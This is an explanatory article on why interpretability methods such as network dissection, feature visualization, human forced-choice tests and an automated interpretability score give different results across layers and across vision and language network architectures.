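# Why interpretability techniques work on some neural network layers and architectures but not others

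## Layers, architectures and what it means for a technique to work

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody decides in advance what any of those numbers will represent. Researchers have built techniques to find out afterwards. Different techniques produce pictures, labels, scores or, for language models, words.

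How well an interpretability technique works depends heavily on the layer and network a researcher applies it to. A method that gives clear results on one layer of an image classifier may return noise a few layers later, or on a different classifier that does the same task. Much of the early work studied image classifiers, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers developed most current methods on language models with a single architecture, the transformer. Comparing results across the two groups requires some knowledge of how both kinds of network work.

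### The parts of a network

A network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a new array of numbers from the one it receives, using weights set during training. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's activation map, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. The layer stacks the maps from all its filters as channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph.

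A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer, treated as a single thing to explain. Usage varies. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) uses "neuron" for a channel's value at one position and distinguishes it from the whole channel. Most of the paper's images visualize whole channels.

After the weighted sum, most of these networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Many networks also normalise activations, rescaling them to keep them in a steady range during training. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its mean and spread over a batch of training images. Layer normalisation uses the mean and spread of all the numbers at one position in a single input.

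The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect one value in its activation map. It grows with depth. Two stacked layers of 3×3 filters give a 5×5 field, and three give 7×7. Pooling, which shrinks a map by, for example, keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 square, makes the field grow faster. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) has the general formulas, which give an upper limit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the actual influence falls off in a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. A unit's full receptive field, outlined on a photograph, will therefore usually cover more than the unit depends on.

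### Six architectures

AlexNet is the oldest network commonly used to test interpretability techniques. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). It has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and about 60 million weights. The first layer's filters are large, at 11×11 pixels, and move four pixels at a time.

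VGG keeps the plain sequence of layers and makes it deeper. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes versions with 11 to 19 layers of weights, using 3×3 filters almost throughout. The network has no branches or shortcuts, so each layer receives input only from the layer immediately before it. Only one version uses normalisation.

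GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, dates from the same year. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it from blocks in which several branches with filters of different sizes run in parallel on the same input. Each block concatenates the branches' outputs as separate channels. The network is 22 layers deep and has about a twelfth of AlexNet's weights, partly because it ends in average pooling and one fully connected layer, while AlexNet and VGG have several fully connected layers.

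*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet after finding that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than a plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). The deeper network also did worse on its own training data, so overfitting could not be the reason. ResNet uses residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. If the block computes F(x) from its input x, it passes on F(x) + x. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and versions with 152 layers trained without trouble. ResNet also applies batch normalisation after every convolution. The addition runs channel by channel, so each channel after the shortcut holds the sum of its earlier value and the block's new output, whereas GoogLeNet's branches each keep their own channels.

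The transformer drops convolution altogether. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed it for translation. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector, a list of 512 numbers in their base model. Each layer then takes two main steps. The first is attention, which moves information between positions:

- From each position's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value.
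- It compares one position's query with the keys of the other positions by multiplying them together, and converts the results into weights that sum to one.
- The output for that position is the sum of the values under those weights.

The second step is a small fully connected network that transforms each position separately. Both steps have residual connections around them, so every layer adds its result to the same running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, the residual stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In a typical language model, a mask restricts attention to the current and earlier tokens, and a final output step turns the last layer's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

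In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied this design to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224×224 image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens, plus one extra token from which the network reads its classification. In the smallest of their three main models, each of the 12 layers outputs 197 vectors of 768 numbers. Attention can link opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter can only combine neighbouring points. The network has to learn which patches are neighbours, because its position markers don't encode this at the start of training.

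### One image through two layers

The difference between a plain stack and parallel branches is easiest to see in the shapes of the arrays. A colour image of 224×224 pixels enters the 16-layer VGG, a plain stack, as a 224×224×3 array. After seven convolutional layers and three rounds of pooling, it has become a 28×28×256 array, which is a coarse grid of 784 positions with 256 channels at each.

The next layer has 512 filters. Each covers a 3×3 square of the grid across all 256 channels, so it has 2,304 weights, and the whole layer has about 1.2 million. The layer applies every filter at every position, with a border of zeros around the edge so that the grid keeps its size. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, and the result is a 28×28×512 array. All 512 units have a theoretical receptive field of 60×60 pixels in the original image.

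GoogLeNet reduces the same image to a 28×28 grid with 192 channels much sooner, after two main convolutions and two rounds of pooling. Its first Inception block then passes this array through four parallel branches.

| Branch | Steps | Channels out | Theoretical receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 1×1 filters | 64 | 27×27 pixels |
| 3×3 | 1×1 filters reduce 192 channels to 96, then 3×3 filters | 128 | 43×43 pixels |
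| 5×5 | 1×1 filters reduce 192 channels to 16, then 5×5 filters | 32 | 59×59 pixels |
| Pooling | 3×3 max-pooling, then 1×1 filters | 32 | 43×43 pixels |

The block joins the four results into one array of 28×28×256. The 1×1 filters at the start of two branches save computation, and the whole block has about 160,000 weights, less than a seventh as many as the single VGG layer. The last column matters as much to anyone studying the units, because units in the same GoogLeNet layer can differ by a factor of two in the width of the image region they depend on, and different branches compute them. A GoogLeNet layer and a VGG layer are therefore not quite the same sort of object, so comparisons between them need care.

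### The main techniques

One family of techniques scores how well units match concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) measures how well the places where a unit is most active overlap with image regions that people have already labelled as, say, a bus, a wheel or a chequered texture. A simpler approach is to collect natural exemplars, the dataset images that activate a unit most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Feature visualization instead makes a new image by optimising its pixels until the chosen unit responds strongly.

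Attribution methods score how much each part of a particular input contributed to the output, often shown as a heat map over the image. Other techniques examine a whole layer at once. A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. If it succeeds, this shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. A lens translates an intermediate layer of a language model into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which passes the layer's activations directly to the model's final output step and reads off the highest-scoring tokens.

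### Three senses of "works"

People may mean quite different things when they say an interpretability technique works on a network. The least demanding meaning is that the output looks clear to a person, but a clear output can still mislead. Olah and colleagues give an example from GoogLeNet, where the synthetic image for one unit looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several images for the same unit and pushed them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was mostly the texture of fur. The dataset images that activated the unit included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog. Anyone who relied on the first image would have given the unit the wrong name.

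A more demanding standard is faithfulness, which requires a technique's output to reflect what the network computes. The usual test is to alter the part of the network that the explanation credits and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. Some attribution methods can be ruled out without this test, because researchers have found, as Barez and colleagues report, that their results are insensitive to the network's weights. A heat map that stays much the same when the weights change cannot explain what the weights do, even if it outlines the object in the image neatly. Barez and colleagues also complain that researchers tend to show how understandable their explanations are and give less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

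Another standard is usefulness, meaning whether the output helps someone predict or change what the network does. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring it by asking people to predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation, and taking the difference in how often they are right. An incomplete account can still be useful. Researchers have found that they can make a language model refuse more or fewer requests by adjusting its residual stream along a single direction (a fixed mixture of the stream's numbers), though this direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal. Conversely, a researcher can correctly identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention, and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, for instance because other parts of the network compensate. So ranking networks by how clear their units look may give a different order from ranking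 them by either of the other standards.

### Opaque network or ill-suited technique

A technique may sometimes return noise because the network's internals are disordered, at least from a human point of view. Networks can hold concepts, meaning stable and reusable pieces of information, that people have no words for. For example, a network that plays Go might track a property of board positions that no player has ever named. Even a wholly faithful technique would then produce results that researchers couldn't understand, and the network would be opaque.

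In other cases, the network contains something a person could understand, but the technique relies on an assumption that is false for that network. The logit lens, for example, is accurate only if an intermediate layer already stores its information in the format that the final output step uses. Many layers don't, so the lens can produce unrelated tokens even when the information is present. Researchers can get more out of these layers by first learning a translation from each layer's format to the final one. This kind of failure comes from a mismatch between the technique and the network, and is weak evidence about how understandable the network is.

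The two explanations, that the technique is ill-suited or that the network is opaque, call for different responses, and the first is easier to establish. If a second technique with different assumptions succeeds, the original one was ill-suited. But if the second also fails, a third might still succeed, so any conclusion that a network is opaque is provisional.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a failure comes from the layer or from the technique. One unit in the later part of GoogLeNet responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, so it looks opaque to someone who wants an explanation for each unit. But the layer may be storing ordinary concepts across mixtures of units, as it would under superposition, where a layer holds more features than it has units. In that case, the mistake was to expect a single unit to mean something on its own. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues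 lean towards this second explanation. They suggest, based on units like this one, that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

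## How networks are scored for interpretability, and which come out ahead

Most rankings of networks by interpretability are still based on tests of one unit at a time, despite Olah and colleagues' doubts about single neurons. ResNet ranks first on the oldest measure, VGG on the same measure divided by the number of units, and GoogLeNet on a measure that covers 835 networks. These differences seem to come mostly from what each method counts as interpretable.

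### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet by matching their units to labelled image regions. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, in which each layer of a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. The labels come from Broden, which merges several older image datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.

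The procedure for one unit is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, taken over all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and keep the pixels above that level. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that the mask and the label share, and divide by the pixels that either of them covers. Both counts are totals over many images. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
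5. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If the value is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

Suppose a unit is scored for the concept "wheel" on three images of 100 pixels each. In the first image, the label covers 20 pixels, the unit's mask covers 12, and they share 8, so together they cover 24. The second image has no wheel, but the unit responds to 6 pixels. The third has 10 wheel pixels, all of which the unit misses. The shared pixels total 8 and the covered pixels total 24 + 6 + 10 = 40, which gives an IoU of 0.20. This is well above the cutoff, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though it missed one wheel entirely and responded to something else in another image.

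A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Zhou and colleagues report that stricter or looser thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the order of the networks stable. The 0.5% rule makes high scores impossible for some concepts. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 20% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.025, even when every active pixel falls inside the label. The rule therefore favours small and specific things, by design. With a looser activation level, a unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses are both labelled as detectors of the colour brown.

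Crowd workers accepted 71% of the method's labels for AlexNet's last convolutional layer as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having too few colours and textures to describe most of the units there. A unit that detects any other concept missing from Broden would also count as uninterpretable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room. A unit that responds to several unrelated things can still count as interpretable, because the method keeps only its best label. One GoogLeNet unit in their examples responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

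### Why VGG leads per unit

A layer's overall score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector, so ten dog detectors count once. Comparing the last convolutional layer of each network, Zhou and colleagues found that ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided this count by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first.

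The layers have very different widths. The table gives the number of channels at the end of each network's convolutional part in its standard design, and the highest share of units that could be unique detectors with only 1,197 concepts to detect.

| Network (in order of unique detectors) | Units in last layer | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 58% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 54% |
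| VGG-16 | 512 | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | 100% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% |

ResNet has four times as many units as VGG. It detects more concepts, but fewer than four times as many, so it has fewer concepts per unit. Repeated detectors lower this ratio further in wide layers, since a second bus detector adds a unit but no new concept. The plain count of concepts favours wide layers, because each extra unit is another chance to match something on the list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count might favour large networks but prefer it because it better reflects the range of concepts a network has learned.

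Width can't fully explain the differences per unit. AlexNet's last layer is half as wide as VGG's, yet VGG has more unique detectors per unit, so it must have more than twice as many in total. VGG also has more in total than GoogLeNet, from half as many units. On the per-unit measure, VGG's last layer does look unusually easy to label, and someone who picks a unit at random is more likely to find a nameable concept in VGG than in ResNet.

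These counts also depend on the training data and task, not only on the architecture. The same networks had more detectors after training on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, than after training on ImageNet, probably because recognising the many objects in a scene helps to identify it. AlexNets trained without human labels developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. One that was trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its input had no colour.

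### Asking people to predict a unit

Another approach is to test whether people can predict what a unit responds to, even if they have no word for it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for nine networks, using a task that Judy Borowski and colleagues devised.

In each trial, the participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. These are either natural images or synthetic ones made by feature visualization. Two new natural photographs always appear between the two sets, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant has to say which one belongs with the strongly activating set. Guessing would be right half the time. A unit's score is the proportion of correct answers.

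Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network in the main comparison, with 30 people judging each unit. Across all their experiments, they covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks for attention and data quality. The networks were GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, a vision transformer, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network with design choices taken from transformers), three versions of ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to their captions. The study didn't include VGG or AlexNet, so it can't confirm or contradict VGG's good results on Network Dissection.

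With natural exemplars, every network scored about 80%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine at 6.8 million weights. ConvNeXt, with 89 million weights, did worse, and so did the vision transformers. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made little difference to the average score. Networks whose mistakes resembled human mistakes were no easier to interpret.

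I would not read much into small gaps here. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, which Zimmermann and colleagues regarded as the smallest that would matter in practice. They also sampled GoogLeNet units only at the ends of Inception blocks, whereas in the other convolutional networks they included units from normalisation layers, which scored slightly lower than convolutional layers in their later automated work. This difference in sampling could explain part of GoogLeNet's advantage.

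Zimmermann and colleagues found synthetic images less helpful than natural exemplars for every network on which they compared the two. They left out the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. One of the networks they compared was a ResNet-50 trained to be adversarially robust, meaning it resists tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. With synthetic images, people predicted its units' responses significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. Natural exemplars were still far more helpful than synthetic images for the robust network.

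The scores of about 80% depend on the task being very easy. The two new photographs come from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range across more than a million images. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained counterpart, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, first from the 99th percentile of activation, then from the 95th and 85th. Scores fell sharply at the first step, and with synthetic references they fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

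The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to another slightly lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the activations of 15 units and found none, but those units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder test. A single smooth peak also doesn't prove that a unit responds to only one thing. Still, people who have seen only a unit's top images seem to know little about how it responds to other images.

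### An automatic version of the test

The nine-network study cost about $12,000 and estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost another $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program. Its Machine Interpretability Score relies on DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

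Call the strongly activating photograph q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻, and call the matching sets of reference images E⁺ and E⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average DreamSim similarity between a photograph and the images in a set. The program computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

D is large when each photograph resembles its own set more than the other one. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then converts D into a probability of choosing correctly:

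p = σ(αD)

The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. The constant α controls how confident the program is, and the paper sets it to 0.16 by fitting it to human scores for 5% of the units.

The formula should probably divide D by 0.16, because multiplying, as printed, can't produce the scores in the paper. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so D can never exceed 4. Multiplying by 0.16 gives at most 0.64, and σ(0.64) is about 0.65, yet the paper reports network averages of 0.80 to 0.91. Division can give scores in that range. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to its own set and 0.30 to the other, while q⁻ has 0.40 to its own set and 0.30 to the other. Then D is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which gives a probability of 0.87 with division and 0.51 with multiplication.

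The score agrees well with human scores. Across the individual units from the earlier study, the correlation was 0.80, close to the 0.82 that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated as the maximum possible given the noise in the human data. The correlation for whole networks was 0.98, but this is less impressive than it looks because it covers only 14 experimental conditions, some of which are the same network tested in different settings, and large differences in difficulty make a high correlation easier to get.

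For a better check, Zimmermann and colleagues made predictions in advance. They used the score to select the units it predicted would be easiest and hardest, choosing from units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested, and then recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with a correlation of 0.85.

GoogLeNet had the highest average score, 0.908, in a comparison of 835 networks with more than 70 million scored units. The best units scored about 0.95 in every network, and networks differed mainly in how many low-scoring units they had. In the networks whose scores varied most, the units formed two groups, one with ordinary scores and one only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. A low average may therefore mean that a network has a minority of very obscure units rather than that all its units are somewhat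 harder to understand.

More accurate networks tended to score lower. The correlation between a network's average score and its ImageNet accuracy is −0.5 in the paper's text (−0.55 by rank) and −0.54 in its figure (−0.59 by rank). A correlation of −0.5 means that accuracy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores between networks, which leaves plenty of room for exceptions. One version of ResNet-50 scored 0.901, only slightly below GoogLeNet, although its accuracy was 12 points higher (81.2% against 69.2%).

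The appendix lists eight versions of VGG among the 835 networks but gives no scores for them, so VGG's rank is unknown. AlexNet is not on the list.

### What the weakly activating images give away

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants can answer the forced-choice task correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the right answer.

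To measure this effect, they kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. The new references carried almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance. Elimination evidently helped more with ResNet-50.

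In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's own baseline, the order reversed, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27. This reversal is less certain than it looks, because ResNet-50's higher baseline left it less room to improve. ResNet-50 had 40 points between its baseline and a perfect score, and ViT-B/32 had about 46. Each gained about 57% of the points available to it, so by that measure they tie. The safest conclusion is that a three-point gap in the original scores can't be used to tell which network is easier to understand.

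The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness because its formula includes the weakly activating set. In the example above, q⁻ was more similar to that set than q⁺ was by 0.10, and this difference contributed a third of D. GoogLeNet could rank first partly because its weakly activating images are easy to recognise. Colin and colleagues did not run their control on GoogLeNet, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

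### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In both, participants see a synthetic image for a feature, nine natural exemplars, and heat maps showing where the feature is active in each exemplar. In the "where" task, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image. In the "what" task, they write a short description of the feature.

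A click's score depends on how active the feature is at that point compared with the rest of the image. A click on a point of average activation scores 50, and one on the most active point scores 100. Descriptions are scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with a CLIP model, between the description and crops from the exemplars. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

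Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the final representation of each network and tested the learned features, rather than individual units, that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. This avoids penalising a network merely for spreading its concepts across several units, but it also means the results describe something different from the earlier rankings.

The study compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models (large general-purpose networks). DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

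| Network | Where (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four similarly sized foundation models on the "where" task and on both measures of the descriptions. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were.

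ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model depends on which attribution method produces the heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from a different method, the lead shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. Choosing features for their importance to ImageNet classification may also favour networks trained on labelled categories.

The best predictor of the scores was locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image. It runs from 0 for activation spread evenly over every pixel to 1 for activation at a single pixel. Locality correlated at 0.91 with the "where" score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense because people can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it is active on a dog's ear than when it is active across half the image. DINOv3,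 whose training explicitly encourages local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures.

These correlations come from only six networks, and some of the correlations are partly built into the method because the same heat maps are used to calculate locality and the "where" score and to choose the crops for the plausibility score. Agreement between descriptions is the cleanest test, and its correlation with locality is barely significant (p = 0.048). In the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a related idea on individual units and found that sharper contrast within a unit's activation map did not predict how well people understood the unit. Locality may matter more for autoencoder features than for units, or the correlations may reflect some other difference between the six networks.

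### Do stronger networks have clearer concepts?

Before most of these measurements existed, Chris Olah, first author of *Feature Visualization*, proposed that stronger models have crisper and more human-like concepts up to about human level, after which the concepts become increasingly alien. The evidence came from image classifiers, where InceptionV1 seemed to have clearer concepts than the weaker AlexNet. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah commented that the post described his views accurately.

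Of the four methods, only Network Dissection covers both GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Its results agree with Olah's view. It finds more unique detectors in GoogLeNet than in AlexNet, and more in ResNet than in either. But GoogLeNet's last layer also has four times as many units as AlexNet's, so its higher count may reflect more chances to match a concept rather than clearer concepts.

Beyond GoogLeNet, interpretability does not appear to keep rising with accuracy. The nine-network study found no improvement as accuracy increased, and the Machine Interpretability Score declined. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship and describe interpretability as independent of performance. However, their correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the "where" score was −0.48, about the same size as the correlation across 835 networks. Their six networks are too few to distinguish a moderate decline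 from no relationship.

A decline doesn't necessarily refute Olah, since he expected one past human level. Colin and colleagues similarly speculate that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are effective but hard for people to understand. But it is hard to decide where human level lies for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. Unless someone fixes that point in advance, either a rise or a fall would fit the hypothesis.

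Measurements taken during training avoid some of this difficulty, because a network early in training is well below human level. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 and found that its Machine Interpretability Score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy rose. This seems to contradict Olah's prediction, but they suspect that the early units detect simple features such as colours and basic shapes, which later give way to more complex ones. Even before training, the network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A high score means that people could predict what activates a unit, which is easy if the unit responds to blue.

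By contrast, when Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to follow an AlexNet through training, they found that detectors for objects and their parts began to appear only after about 10,000 steps. So a network may gain human concepts while its average unit becomes harder to predict. Olah's claim is about concepts, so Network Dissection is the more relevant test, despite its fixed vocabulary and bias towards wide layers.

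Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed the post, made the more basic objection that although image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, it is hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how a network constructs them. Optimising an image to activate a neuron can also produce bizarre pictures when the search is wide enough, which suggests that researchers don't really know what the neuron represents. Even if a network does use human-like concepts, they may be hard to recover from its parts, much as neuroscientists struggle to read a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain. The sharp drop in scores on harder photographs supports Filan's caution, since people who had seen the images that activated a unit most strongly often could not predict its response to others.

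The human studies may also underrate units whose concepts take time to learn. In comments on evhub's post, Olah said he expected some of a strong system's concepts to be unfamiliar but learnable with effort, and that studying ImageNet models had taught him a great deal about telling dog breeds apart. Participants in the forced-choice study had no such opportunity to learn. Their pay implies that they spent about 11 minutes on 50 or so trials, or roughly 13 seconds each. A unit that distinguishes two kinds of terrier could easily fail that test and still be clear to someone who had studied it for an afternoon.

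## How interpretability changes with depth, width and layer type

An average for a whole network can hide large differences between its layers. Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNet one convolutional layer at a time. For each unit, three people wrote short phrases describing the image patches that activated it most strongly. The unit counted as interpretable if raters then accepted the best phrase. Raters also voted on the label that Network Dissection gave each of these units.

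| Layer | Interpretable units | Share of layer | Colours and textures | Objects, parts and scenes | Human phrases accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 96% | 4% | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 78% | 21% | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 44% | 55% | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 35% | 61% | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 18% | 78% | 91% | 71% |

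The two middle columns classify only the interpretable units, and the few that fit neither column represent materials. Almost all the units that people could describe in the first layer represented colours or textures, while most of those in the fifth layer represented objects.

### Does the vocabulary favour late layers?

The number of unique detectors counted in a layer must depend partly on the available labels. Broden, the dataset that supplies the automatic labels, has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts, but only 47 textures and 11 colours. A layer that detected only colours and textures could have at most 58 unique detectors, however many units it had.

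The votes on automatic labels give a rough idea of how large the problem is. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, so a layer full of textures will tend to do badly at any depth. If raters had accepted each type of label in conv1 as often as they did in conv5, they would have accepted about 58% of conv1's labels. The mix of types therefore accounts for about 13 points of the 34-point gap between the two layers. The other 21 points come from worse labels for the same type of unit. Raters accepted 44% of the colour labels in conv1, compared with 67% in conv5. This may also be a vocabulary problem, since an early unit might respond to the boundary between two colours, while Broden only has labels for single colours.

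The human phrases don't depend on Broden, and by that measure the share of interpretable units still rises from 49% in conv2 to 76% in conv5. So some of the increase with depth seems to be real, at least in AlexNet. But the human count also favours patterns that people can easily put into words, and there is no everyday phrase for stripes of a particular width at a particular angle.

Conv1 gets the worst automatic labels, but it is arguably the easiest layer to understand because its filters act directly on pixels. A researcher can display each filter as a small picture and see what it responds to. For this reason, Zimmermann and colleagues left the first convolutional layers out of their nine-network study.

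Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. This is weaker evidence than the AlexNet table, because those networks get wider with depth and a wider layer has more units that could match a concept. In AlexNet, conv5 is narrower than the two layers before it.

### The curve across 835 networks

The Machine Interpretability Score doesn't use a list of concepts, so it is a partial check on these results. In their comparison of 835 networks, Zimmermann and colleagues left out each network's first and last layers and sorted the rest into 30 bins by relative depth. The average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, then rises steadily until it drops again in the last tenth.

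The correlation between depth and the bin averages was 0.85 for convolutional and linear (fully connected) layers, about the same for layer normalisation, and 0.77 for batch normalisation. Group normalisation, which rescales small groups of channels within one input, showed no overall rise. The averages all lie between roughly 0.78 and 0.90, so even the strongest trend is a modest change in score.

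AlexNet's human counts also dip early and then climb, which suggests a possible reason for the shape. Units near the input often respond to a plain colour and many units near the output respond to objects, both of which are easy to spot in a set of photographs. Units in between may respond to combinations that are neither. This guess doesn't explain the drop in the last tenth. AlexNet's counts can't help explain it either, because Network Dissection covers only the network's convolutional layers, and several fully connected layers follow them.

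### Layer types

Linear layers had the highest average scores in the 835-network comparison, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences were small but statistically significant because of the very large number of units.

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. This can't change which images sit at the two ends of the channel's range, except that a negative multiplier swaps the ends, which the score treats symmetrically. A batch normalisation layer placed directly after a convolution should therefore get exactly the same score as the convolution. The gap between their averages doesn't show that batch normalisation makes a convolution's output harder to understand. It probably arises because the two groups contain different layers, since not every convolution has batch normalisation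 directly after it. It could also depend on whether the software recorded the activations before or after ReLU.

Layer normalisation is different because its scaling varies from image to image, which can change the order of the images. But it is most common in transformers and newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, so its low average may be due more to those architectures than to the layer itself.

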